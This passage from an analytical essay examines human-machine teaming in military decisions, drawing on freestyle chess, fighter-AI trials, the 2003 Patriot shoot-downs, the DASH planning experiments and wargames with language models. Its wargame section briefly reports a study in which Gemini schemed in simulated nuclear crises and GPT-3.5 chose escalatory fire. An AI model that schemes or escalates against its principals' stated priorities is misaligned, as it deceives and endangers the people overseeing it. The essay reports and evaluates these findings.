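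Nobody seems to have measured how much a human partner adds at different speeds with everything else equal. Regan's study for the University at Buffalo covers freestyle events with different clocks but doesn't separate the results by thinking time. In blitz, a human probably adds little because there is so little time to compare engines or explore a line. If a person needs five seconds to read the screen and enter a move, that takes up about 59 percent of an 8.5-second turn but only about 5 percent of a 105-second one.

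The Modern War Institute article on strategic centaurs sets the limit higher. It claims that with 30 to 60 seconds a move, the human "does not add any value", a phrase it quotes without naming the speaker. The 2006 tournaments are roughly consistent with this, since unassisted engines did well at 72.5 seconds a move but failed to reach the final at 105, a pace Nickel called "much more human-like". By 2007, though, the teams no longer had a visible advantage in the qualifier at 105 seconds. The time a person needs therefore grows as the machine improves, because the remaining mistakes are harder to find.

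Correspondence players still report contributing useful work alongside engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes opening research as joint work by the person and the engine. In a forum discussion, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player describes searching opening books for errors and steering opponents into the faulty lines. Players are judging their own usefulness here, and the many draws make their accounts hard to check. Still, the accounts suggest that the remaining human work takes hours or days, and that much of it happens before the game.

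### Work's exceptions

Work never proposed that a person should approve every shot. In December 2015 he said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except when forces are under attack "at machine speeds". His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. It calculates where each rocket will land and holds fire if the rocket will hit empty ground. He also said that a person could not fight off a determined cyber attack at human speed, and he put electronic warfare in the same category. At the Reagan forum he had also included attacks on satellites.

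In March 2016 he stated the exceptions as a rule, saying that the United States would delegate lethal authority to a machine only "in things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare" (Pellerin, 2016, *Work*).

Read literally, the rule would exclude most missile defence. People react to a signal in about a quarter of a second, so an operator with 49 seconds has plenty of time to press a button, but may not have time to find out whether the machine has made a mistake. If "reaction time" means the time a person needs to make a good decision, the exception becomes much larger. Work seems to have meant something like this, since he included air defence.

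How much of combat Work's exceptions remove from the chess analogy depends on whether decisions are measured by number or by importance. In the December speech he named three problems that a future American force would face: breaking into a region defended by long-range guided missiles, fighting an equally advanced enemy once there, and doing both under intense cyber and electronic attack. His exceptions cover the defensive part of the first problem and most of the third. People would still decide where to send the force, what to attack and how to adjust the next salvo. A single large raid might require hundreds of air-defence engagements but only a few decisions of that kind, so the exceptions could cover most of the decisions in a battle and still leave many of the most important ones to people.

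The share is also likely to grow, because Work defined the exception by speed and faster weapons would bring more tasks into it. He expected hypersonic missiles and weapons that strike at the speed of light. An enemy can also bring tasks into the exception by attacking faster than people can follow. But some of his examples of modern speed were still slow by this standard. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that Russian artillery hit them within minutes of their using the radio, which leaves about as much time as one or two moves in freestyle chess.

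### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs flew simulated F-16s against each other and the winner then fought a human pilot. Falco, a program from a small company called Heron Systems, won. According to DARPA (2020), it then beat an operational F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", in five straight dogfights. Banger was an instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

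Aviation Week's *DARPA* describes several conditions that helped the program. Falco received perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, while Banger had to look for his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Neither aircraft had a real gun. Instead, each side scored damage by keeping the other aircraft inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, which rewarded fine control and meant that the program did not have to learn when to fire. In training, safety rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to shoot from some head-on angles. Both aircraft routinely broke these limits in the simulation, but Banger said that his habits made him uncomfortable with such moves and that the program exploited this.

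Other conditions helped Banger. He did not feel the physical strain of tight turns and, unlike the program, he could learn between fights. In the last fight he flew down to the lowest permitted altitude. Heron's programs had crashed there in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but Heron had since corrected the fault, and Falco won again.

The result shows that a machine could beat a skilled pilot in a close gunfight when it could see everything, but not how a team would have done, because no team took part. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, faster than a person can react, so nobody could have reviewed its decisions one by one as Cramton and Stephen did in chess. A person could have contributed only before the fight or at a higher level, for instance by deciding whether to fight at all. Tim Grayson of DARPA similarly called dogfighting a "closed-world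 problem" that a program could learn well, but thought at the time that machines were still far from making the intuitive decisions involved in managing a battle.

DARPA then moved from the simulator to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that in 2023 AI programs flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the next year Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in an AI-controlled F-16 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. DARPA later said the dogfights proved that an AI agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight, which is a weaker claim than saying it would win.

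The most important advance since then is that the program has worked from a live sensor, without the perfect information that Falco had. In April 2026 the X-62A carried out 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor that tracks the heat of other aircraft. The Air Force revealed the tests on 4 August (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier flights typically relied on simulated sensor data because real data are noisy and incomplete.

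This weakens but doesn't remove the objection that such programs work only in a tidy simulation. The target was a single T-38 training jet, and an intercept means reaching a good position against another aircraft, not surviving a fight with it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports the number of intercepts but not the number of failed attempts, and it doesn't compare the results with those of a pilot who had the same sensor. A safety pilot was aboard on every flight.

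DARPA (2026) reported in July that AI was also flying ordinary F-16s fitted with a new control kit. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the AI and can take over by flipping a switch. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the project, said that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in "the extreme fog and friction of modern warfare". DARPA plans to use these aircraft to prepare for fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, in which human pilots would command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Those fights should give a pilot somewhat more time than a dogfight does, but everyone involved can also see less of what is happening.

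None of these flights was combat. For that, the best-documented case of people supervising a fast machine is much older.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describes its two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends an engagement and the crew decides, while in automatic mode the system fires without waiting for the crew. Crews had little time to decide, because one type of Iraqi missile reached its target in only three to four minutes and another in six to seven.

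On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the inquiry's account in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

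The lecture slides from MIT suggest that the Patriot was probably in automatic mode during the shoot-downs. The British inquiry is the better source on the Tornado, since it had witness statements and shared information with the American investigators. It reported that the Patriot's crew launched the missile, so a person made the final decision and the team was a centaur by the usual definition.

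The Patriot crew lacked almost everything that had made Cramton and Stephen useful partners. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals in use, and the Tornado's equipment for the other had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

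More time might have saved the Tornado without any special insight from the crew. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the missile is real, a crew that waits may lose its radar and be killed, so waiting longer makes sense only when the crew has reason to think that most such alarms are false.

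The planners had more opportunity to know this than the crew did. They had given the computer very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for such a missile. If there are 10,000 friendly flights for every real missile, the crew will see ten false alarms for each true one. An officer with a week to plan can do this calculation and tighten the criteria, while one with a minute has only a symbol to go on.

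In early April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, this time after classifying the aircraft as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also describes a third incident, in which an American jet fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, then examined the system's performance. SpaceNews reports that the panel found the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors.

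Giving the operators a greater role would have done little to protect the Tornado without these other improvements. The crew already decided whether to fire, and US Central Command found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS. The power to refuse doesn't help a crew whose screen, training and missing reply all lead them to fire. The Patriot's history was still relevant to Work's programme. In his preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), Scharre presents decades of experience with the system as a guide for the Third Offset.

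### Decisions that take hours or days

Freestyle chess time limits suit campaign planning much better. A staff with 24 hours to choose between two plans has as much time for that one decision as each side in the 2005 tournament had for about 820 moves, or 20 full games. It can run several programs, investigate why they disagree and send someone to check a doubtful report. The Modern War Institute article proposes using strategic centaurs at this level. Experiments are needed to show whether staffs use the extra hours well, since planners rarely get feedback as clear as chess players do.

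The hours available for a decision may also disappear. The same article cites the French historian Marc Bloch, who served on an army staff in 1940 and blamed France's defeat partly on its commanders' slow, inflexible thinking. It warns that a side that falls behind in AI-aided decisions may never catch up, and that the hope of moving first could lead to accidental war. As with Hill and Gerras's conveyor belt, though, it matters who sets the pace. Nobody can extend the deadline set by a missile's speed, but leaders partly set their own deadline for starting a campaign.

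Slow decisions also shape the fast ones. The British inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published procedure for returning aircraft. If the people who wrote that procedure had checked the Patriot batteries' positions and range on a map some days earlier, the Tornado might have taken a different route. That could have prevented the accident without anyone having to outperform a computer in one minute.

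### Setting limits in advance

A commander can therefore control a fast machine by setting limits beforehand, such as an area, a period, a type of target or a maximum number of shots. In April 2026 the X-62A's operators tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The aircraft can then make its own decisions many times a second within limits that people have had weeks to consider.

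The most detailed proposal for how a commander would do this comes from Palmer, in *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*, which won an Air University essay contest in 2024. Palmer, an Air Force electronic warfare officer, wants doctrine to recognise three modes:

- With a human *in* the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves.
- With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless a person stops it.
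- With a human *out of* the loop, it acts alone.

The air commander would choose the mode before or during an attack and announce it through the usual written instructions or by voice. The choice would depend on the number and type of threats, the quality of the machine, and politics. A person would stay in the loop for sensitive operations, such as strikes on high-value targets.

In Palmer's example, a swarm of drones attacks across a whole region. Suppose that 60 drones arrive in ten minutes and an officer needs 30 seconds to approve each engagement. An officer in the loop can approve only 20, and the other 40 drones reach their targets. If the officer is on the loop, the machine can engage all 60 without waiting for approval, but the officer still has only ten minutes, an average of ten seconds per engagement, to notice that one of them is against a friendly aircraft. Palmer acknowledges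 that it can be hard to determine how or when a person can intervene.

Palmer supports the proposal with the 2005 chess tournament, where he says teams of humans and machines did better "across the board" than either alone. Dieb Fritz's sixth place contradicts that. A more basic fault in the comparison is that Cramton and Stephen chose moves during the game. An officer who sets limits and then lets the machine act is closer to Sujay Jagannathan, who prepared Mission Control, an entry that counted as an unassisted engine, not a centaur.

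By the usual definition, a team is a centaur if an officer is in the loop, or is on the loop with enough time and information to use the veto. If the officer can only set limits, the machine makes the final decision about each action, so the team is not a centaur at that level. It isn't a minotaur either, because the machine gives nobody orders. Scharre's broader use of "centaur" would still include it, but then the 2005 freestyle chess result is little evidence about whether such a team will win.

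Limits set in advance can still be a form of human control, and sometimes a better one than approval under pressure. It is also fairer to blame the people who set the Patriot's criteria than the crew who relied on them, because the crew had far less time to think. But a limit works only if the system can detect when it applies. A rule that a battery may fire by itself only at ballistic missiles would not have protected the F/A-18, because the system had classified it as a ballistic missile. A rule against firing into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft depends less on identifying what is flying there, though an enemy who discovers the corridor can use it too.

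Limits also go out of date. An officer who approves each shot can respond to a new enemy tactic as soon as someone spots it, but a machine will follow its limits until somebody changes them. Work's imagined missile commander can change them in the pause between salvos. A battery under continuous attack may have no pause, and its commander then has to choose between keeping limits that no longer fit and switching off the only system fast enough to defend the battery.

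## Tests of human-machine teams outside chess

Experiments can show how well different human-machine arrangements perform, if they compare the right things. The results would be useful to a battery commander who has to choose between approving each shot and letting the system fire within limits, and to a staff that plans air strikes with a machine's help.

### The three-arm test

Work claimed that a team would beat both a person alone and a machine alone. Testing this claim requires three groups: people alone, the machine alone, and people working with the machine. All three must do the same task with the same information and deadline. The same judges should score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them.

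Many experiments don't test the machine alone, so they can't show whether the team does better than the machine would by itself. Suppose officers correctly identify 60 of 100 targets without help and 80 with a machine. If the machine alone would have identified 70, the officers added ten, but if it would have identified 85, the team got five fewer than the machine would have.

Testing officers and the machine only separately doesn't show how well they would perform together. If officers identify 60 targets and the machine 85, the two together might identify 95 or only 75, depending on which of the machine's answers the officers overrule.

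A trial that compares people with and without a machine can't test Work's claim, but it can still be useful. An army that has decided to keep a person in charge for legal or moral reasons may only need to know whether the machine helps that person.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, screened 5,126 papers for experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 74 such papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which reported 106 experiments. Participants included doctors, students and online workers. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the review covered 370 results.

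To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

g = (team's average score − comparison average) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. A positive figure means that the team did better.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
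| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and machine | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were stronger than the machine | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the machine was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would rank at about the 74th percentile among people working alone, but at about the 41st among the scores of whichever partner, human or machine, was better alone. Researchers who compared teams only with people working alone would have reported a clear advantage for teams.

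Comparing a team with the better of its two members is slightly biased against the team, because the higher of two measured scores is partly due to luck. But this bias would apply whichever partner was stronger, and in these experiments teams did well when the person was stronger. Results also varied widely around the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 percent of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

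Experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate machines for different tasks illustrate the effect of the relative strength of people and machines. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the team 69 percent. When classifying pictures of birds, the machine was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent.

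Both teams had room to improve on their better member. If the person's mistakes had been independent of the machine's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. The bird-watchers achieved most of that possible improvement because they could usually tell which answer to trust, while the people reading hotel reviews could not. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than a machine at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

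This finding is hard to reconcile with Kasparov's formula, because Cramton and Stephen calculated much less well than their engines and still knew when to reject a move. But they had learned this from long practice, which an online worker who has just started using the machine lacks. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence about ordinary users than about people who are expert at working with a particular machine.

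The type of task also mattered. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of answers, as when they pick a chess move or say whether a lorry is a missile launcher. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, and the difference was statistically significant, but only 34 of the results involved creation, too few to show that teams gained there. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts a machine can fill in. Writing a plan of attack looks more like creation, so a human partner may be more useful there than in approving targets.

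In more than 95 percent of the human-machine systems, the person made the final decision, so nearly all were centaurs. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. Those teams outperformed both the person alone and the machine alone by 0.22 on average, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large gain or a substantial loss. The division of labour that Scharre recommends is therefore almost untested.

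The experiments also predate most of today's AI. As machines get better, they will outperform people at more tasks, and teams lost when the machine was better than the person. But newer language models are much better at producing text and plans, and teams seemed to gain on that kind of work. The meta-analysis can't show which effect is larger.

### How far people trust the machine

A person can worsen a team's result through automation bias or through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies in a 2024 survey experiment in nine countries. Participants had to identify targets in a hypothetical military task, with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

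*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 702 members of the public from that experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who took part in May 2025. The two groups were similar in age and education. There was some evidence that the cadets had a more realistic view of the benefits and risks of AI than the civilians.

Comparing how cadets respond to advice from an algorithm and from an analyst is a good way to separate distrust of machines from distrust of advice in general. But it can't show whether a cadet with an algorithm does better than the algorithm alone. Cadets also differ from civilians in more than their training, since they chose a military career and were selected by the academy. Their situation had little in common with that of the Patriot crew in 2003, who believed they had a minute to live.

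Engineers have often tried to improve people's trust by having the machine explain itself. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024), an analyst at RAND, argues that this tends to backfire, because in repeated experiments explanations made people defer to the machine more without making the team more accurate. Ryseff reasons that people who don't know how to find the right answer take an explanation as a sign of thorough work, while those who do know don't need it. This is slightly oversimplified, because an explanation can also reveal that the machine omitted something, such as fuel. Still, Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing people how confident the machine was.

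Ryseff would rather build machines whose skills differ from those of their users. He gives the example of a system that looks for roadside bombs. If people find 70 of 100 bombs, a system that finds 65, mostly the badly hidden ones, might find only five that people miss, which brings the team to 75. A system that finds just 20 bombs, all of them among the 30 that people miss, brings the team to 90. Buyers who tested the machines alone would choose the first system, but the team scores in the three-arm test would show them that the second is more useful.

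### The Air Force planning experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-publicised military tests, a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Since 2025 it has invited companies to Las Vegas to build AI tools for its battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during an operation. In May 2026 it held a larger version, MASH, which linked several tools.

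| Event | Task | Arms with published results | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Staff decisions, such as strikes and refuelling | People alone; team | Team seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing weapons for targets | People alone; machine alone | 3 plans in 16 minutes by people; 10 in 8 seconds by machine |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Complete courses of action | People alone; best machine alone | 48% workable in 19 minutes by people; 97% in under a minute by machine |
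| MASH, May 2026 | Three linked steps, from identifying a threat to planning a response | People alone; team | One task an hour without the tools; five or six with them, by one officer's account |

None of these events has a published score for all three arms. The Air Force also ran the experiments, entered its own software team and released the results, so none of the figures comes from an independent judge.

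#### DASH 1

American and Canadian staff first worked through a combat scenario without AI, then through a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's claim that with AI they made decisions seven times faster and dealt with twice as many problems. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the staff had already done one scenario, but practice alone would hardly make people seven times faster.

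Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force's DASH project, told Breaking Defense that the machines made about as many errors as people. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* quotes him making a stronger claim, that machine support can improve "decision quality".

#### DASH 2

The task in July 2025 was to choose the best available weapon for each target. This can mean combining a bomb on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, a surveillance plane and a data link. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that one airman's crew took about ten minutes to do this by hand. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

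Colonel John Ohlund, who now directs the project, said the software's error rate was similar to that of humans. About 70 percent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and he said a single correction would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The correction came too late to test, so the higher figure is an estimate. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools. But the figures in the release cover the software's output, not the teams' decisions.

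Two months later, Major General Robert Claude was more critical, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. The errors, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather, were subtle enough that an expert might have needed some time to spot them.

Checking the plans reduces the speed advantage. Producing ten plans in eight seconds is 400 times as fast as producing three in 16 minutes. If an officer then needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the team takes 608 seconds, or about one minute per checked plan. People alone took more than five minutes per plan, so the team still has a large advantage, at about five times the speed, but checking takes nearly all of its time.

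Checking plans is also more forgiving than overruling a chess engine. A player who rejects the best move has to play a worse one, whereas an officer who rejects a good plan still has others to choose from. Suppose 70 percent of the machine's plans are workable, and the officer approves 90 percent of the workable ones and 40 percent of the rest. The share of approved plans that are workable is then

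(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 84%.

This officer makes many mistakes but improves the commander's chance of getting a workable plan from 70 to 84 percent. With enough plans and time, an officer can help just by being more likely to approve a good plan than a bad one. This may be the best argument for a human partner in military planning, and it has no close equivalent in chess. The argument fails if all the plans share a flaw, such as when the software never considers the weather.

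#### DASH 3

In the third experiment, crews and machines had to produce complete courses of action. The problems included planning an air strike, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official figures, including 97 percent for the best machine and 48 percent for the human planners.

The comparison favours the machine because it sets the best tool's score, 97 percent, against a figure for the human plans in general, 48 percent. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the typical tool with the typical crew.

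Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations but not ships or space systems, and one had only two years' training. They had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data. Everybody received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under stress, but the company behind the best tool had put all of it into a form its software could read.

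That preparation was human work, much like Jagannathan's before Mission Control won its qualifier. So the 97 percent describes a machine that people had carefully prepared for this set of problems. It may not do as well when the briefing is wrong or an enemy does something the briefing doesn't cover. The simulation also could not fully represent the effects of weather, which had caused the error Claude described after DASH 2, so the organisers had people add them by hand.

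The Air Force published no score for people working with the tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that crews changed them. It is not known whether the changes helped. The reviewer in the earlier example would raise the share of workable plans from 97 percent to about 98.6 percent, a small gain that could still matter in a real operation. But planners whose own plans worked only 48 percent of the time might not be able to tell which three in a hundred of the machine's plans to reject, although judging a plan is often easier than writing one.

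Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

#### The experiments of 2026

MASH combined three of the steps: identifying what was happening, choosing weapons or other means to respond, and planning courses of action. If each step is right 90 percent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes between steps, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time. A person who checks the result of each step could therefore be more useful than one who sees only the finished plan.

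DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the data analysis was still under way. The best available figure comes from Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could do five or six with the tool. He did not say how many of the results were workable, and his team had a week to practise in between.

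A later DASH event again compared crews with and without the companies' tools. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured each trial in real time, but Henley reports no scores. Ohlund wants future experiments to include ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", which would be more realistic but much harder to score.

### Experts and language models in wargames

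Researchers who compare people with language models in political crises already have this difficulty. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, to advise a US president in a crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses it regardless of their advice, it misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams have to respond.

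Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately. The study tested people alone and machines alone, but no human-machine teams. Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best choice, so it also had no winner. They measured how often people and models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The newer models' lower agreement with the experts may mean that they played worse, better or just differently.

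Some of the differences were alarming. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when it was given the president's priorities, which included avoiding an escalating crisis with China. The models' choices also didn't reflect the personalities of the people they were simulating, even when the researchers described the whole team as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. In simulated discussions, the advisers agreed with one another to a degree that Lamparth and colleagues call farcical. An officer who asked one of these models to simulate a staff debate would have received little criticism of the plan.

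Some teams of human players learned that the new weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on their choices. With only 48 teams, a modest effect could have gone undetected. Still, the human in a centaur is useful largely because a person can rely on the machine less when it is less reliable, and the teams showed no sign of doing this.

An earlier game seems to contradict the finding that models could be more aggressive than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a human team and a generative AI each advised on a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The people were proactive and sometimes aggressive, while the AI was more reactive and defensive. This was a single game, and again no team combined people and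 AI. The two results probably mean that AI behaviour depends heavily on the model, the scenario and the instructions.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), frontier models played against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Claude managed escalation rather like a skilled human leader, GPT was biased towards optimism, and Gemini schemed. An article in War on the Rocks objects that such games offer little insight into a nuclear conflict that people control. The study also had no human group for comparison.

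The games could be more useful as practice. Models can play thousands of them, so an adviser could study where a particular model goes wrong, much as Stephen studied Shredder and Fritz. But the same study warns that a model that seems restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another. Stephen didn't have this problem because his engines played the same game in practice as in the tournament.

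### Staff exercises at the Army War College

Aaron Wilcox and Chase Metcalf helped propose the strategic centaur in 2025. Their 2026 Military Strategy Magazine article, *AI Command and Staff*, describes what happened when staffs tried to work that way in two exercises in July 2025. Both exercises used Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran GPT-4o on a classified network in the planning exercise.

On 18 July a team was planning a campaign in the Pacific. The instructors had discouraged it from using the AI, Donovan, at the start because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because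 of the delay.

This is a clear example of automation bias and of anchoring, which means staying too close to the first answer one hears. The players found the mistake, so they had the knowledge to correct the machine, but they were slow to use that knowledge because they had adopted the machine's plan before making their own. Cramton and Stephen often worked in the opposite order, listing moves from experience before they asked the engines. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise recommend that planners think about a problem before giving it to the AI.

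In the other exercise, on 1 July, army strategists wrote a US response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first suggestion. But neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, and the lead instructor had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason by abduction, because nothing in the scenario or the students' papers would have led it to Taiwan.

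That conclusion is stronger than the exercise supports. The students also missed Taiwan, which doesn't show that people are incapable of abduction. The instructor noticed the omission because he had seen earlier classes discuss Taiwan when it was in the news more. The exercise better supports the lesson that a person and a machine can share a blind spot, in which case combining them doesn't help.

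Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal. They describe how people worked with a machine but give no scores for a staff or a machine working alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might well have kept track of the resource limits. But better models don't necessarily reduce anchoring, because a staff that has seen the machine get 20 plans right has good reason to trust the next one and less practice at finding mistakes.

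### Forecasting as a test of judgment

Forecasting tournaments can test open-ended judgment and still produce a score. Participants estimate the probability of future events, such as a ceasefire by the end of the year, and the organisers wait to see what happens. A common measure is the Brier score. For one question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so false confidence is expensive.

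The organisers can add a team after the tournament by averaging the human and machine forecasts, so the third arm takes almost no extra work. The invented forecasts below are for two events, both of which happen.

| Person's forecasts | Machine's forecasts | Person's score | Machine's score | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 50% and 90% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 50% and 50% | 90% and 90% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

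In the top row, the person and the machine are each good at a different question, and the average does better than either alone. In the bottom row, the machine is better at both questions, and the average is much worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern, although in these two rows nobody is choosing whether to trust the person or the machine.

In a centaur, a person makes the final decision, so an average of forecasts doesn't count as one. To test centaurs, organisers would also have to show people the machine's forecast before they give their own. A military headquarters could do this with questions it already asks, such as whether an enemy brigade will cross a river by Friday. After a few hundred questions, its analysts would know how often they were right to disagree with the machine.

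Scoring would be harder where forecasts affect events. If the commander acts on a forecast of a crossing and the enemy stays put, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right when the analyst made it.

### Evidence from operations

*AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credits an AI tool with saving many aircraft in combat. If he is right, his forces did better with the tool than they would have without it, but his claim leaves open how the tool would have done if nobody could reject its advice.

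Judging the human contribution would require knowing how many recommendations the staff received, how many they rejected, and how many of those rejections were correct. These figures don't appear to be public for the operations of 2025 and 2026. The 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets suggest that staff rarely rejected them, but a low rejection rate can mean either that people weren't checking or that the machine was usually right.

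Even an army with complete records would struggle to get some of the answers. Officers who approve a strike may later learn what it hit, but those who reject one often never find out whether the building was a headquarters or a school. The known results therefore come mostly from recommendations that people accepted, and a staff could reject many good ones without anyone noticing.

An army could fill part of this gap without letting a machine fire by itself. It could run the software alongside one staff that doesn't see its recommendations and another that does, and have the same investigators examine a random sample of all the decisions, including those not to strike. This would compare staff alone, software alone and the two together under real conditions. It would work better for judging whether a vehicle was a launcher, which investigators can sometimes establish afterwards, than for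 judging whether destroying it was worth the risk.
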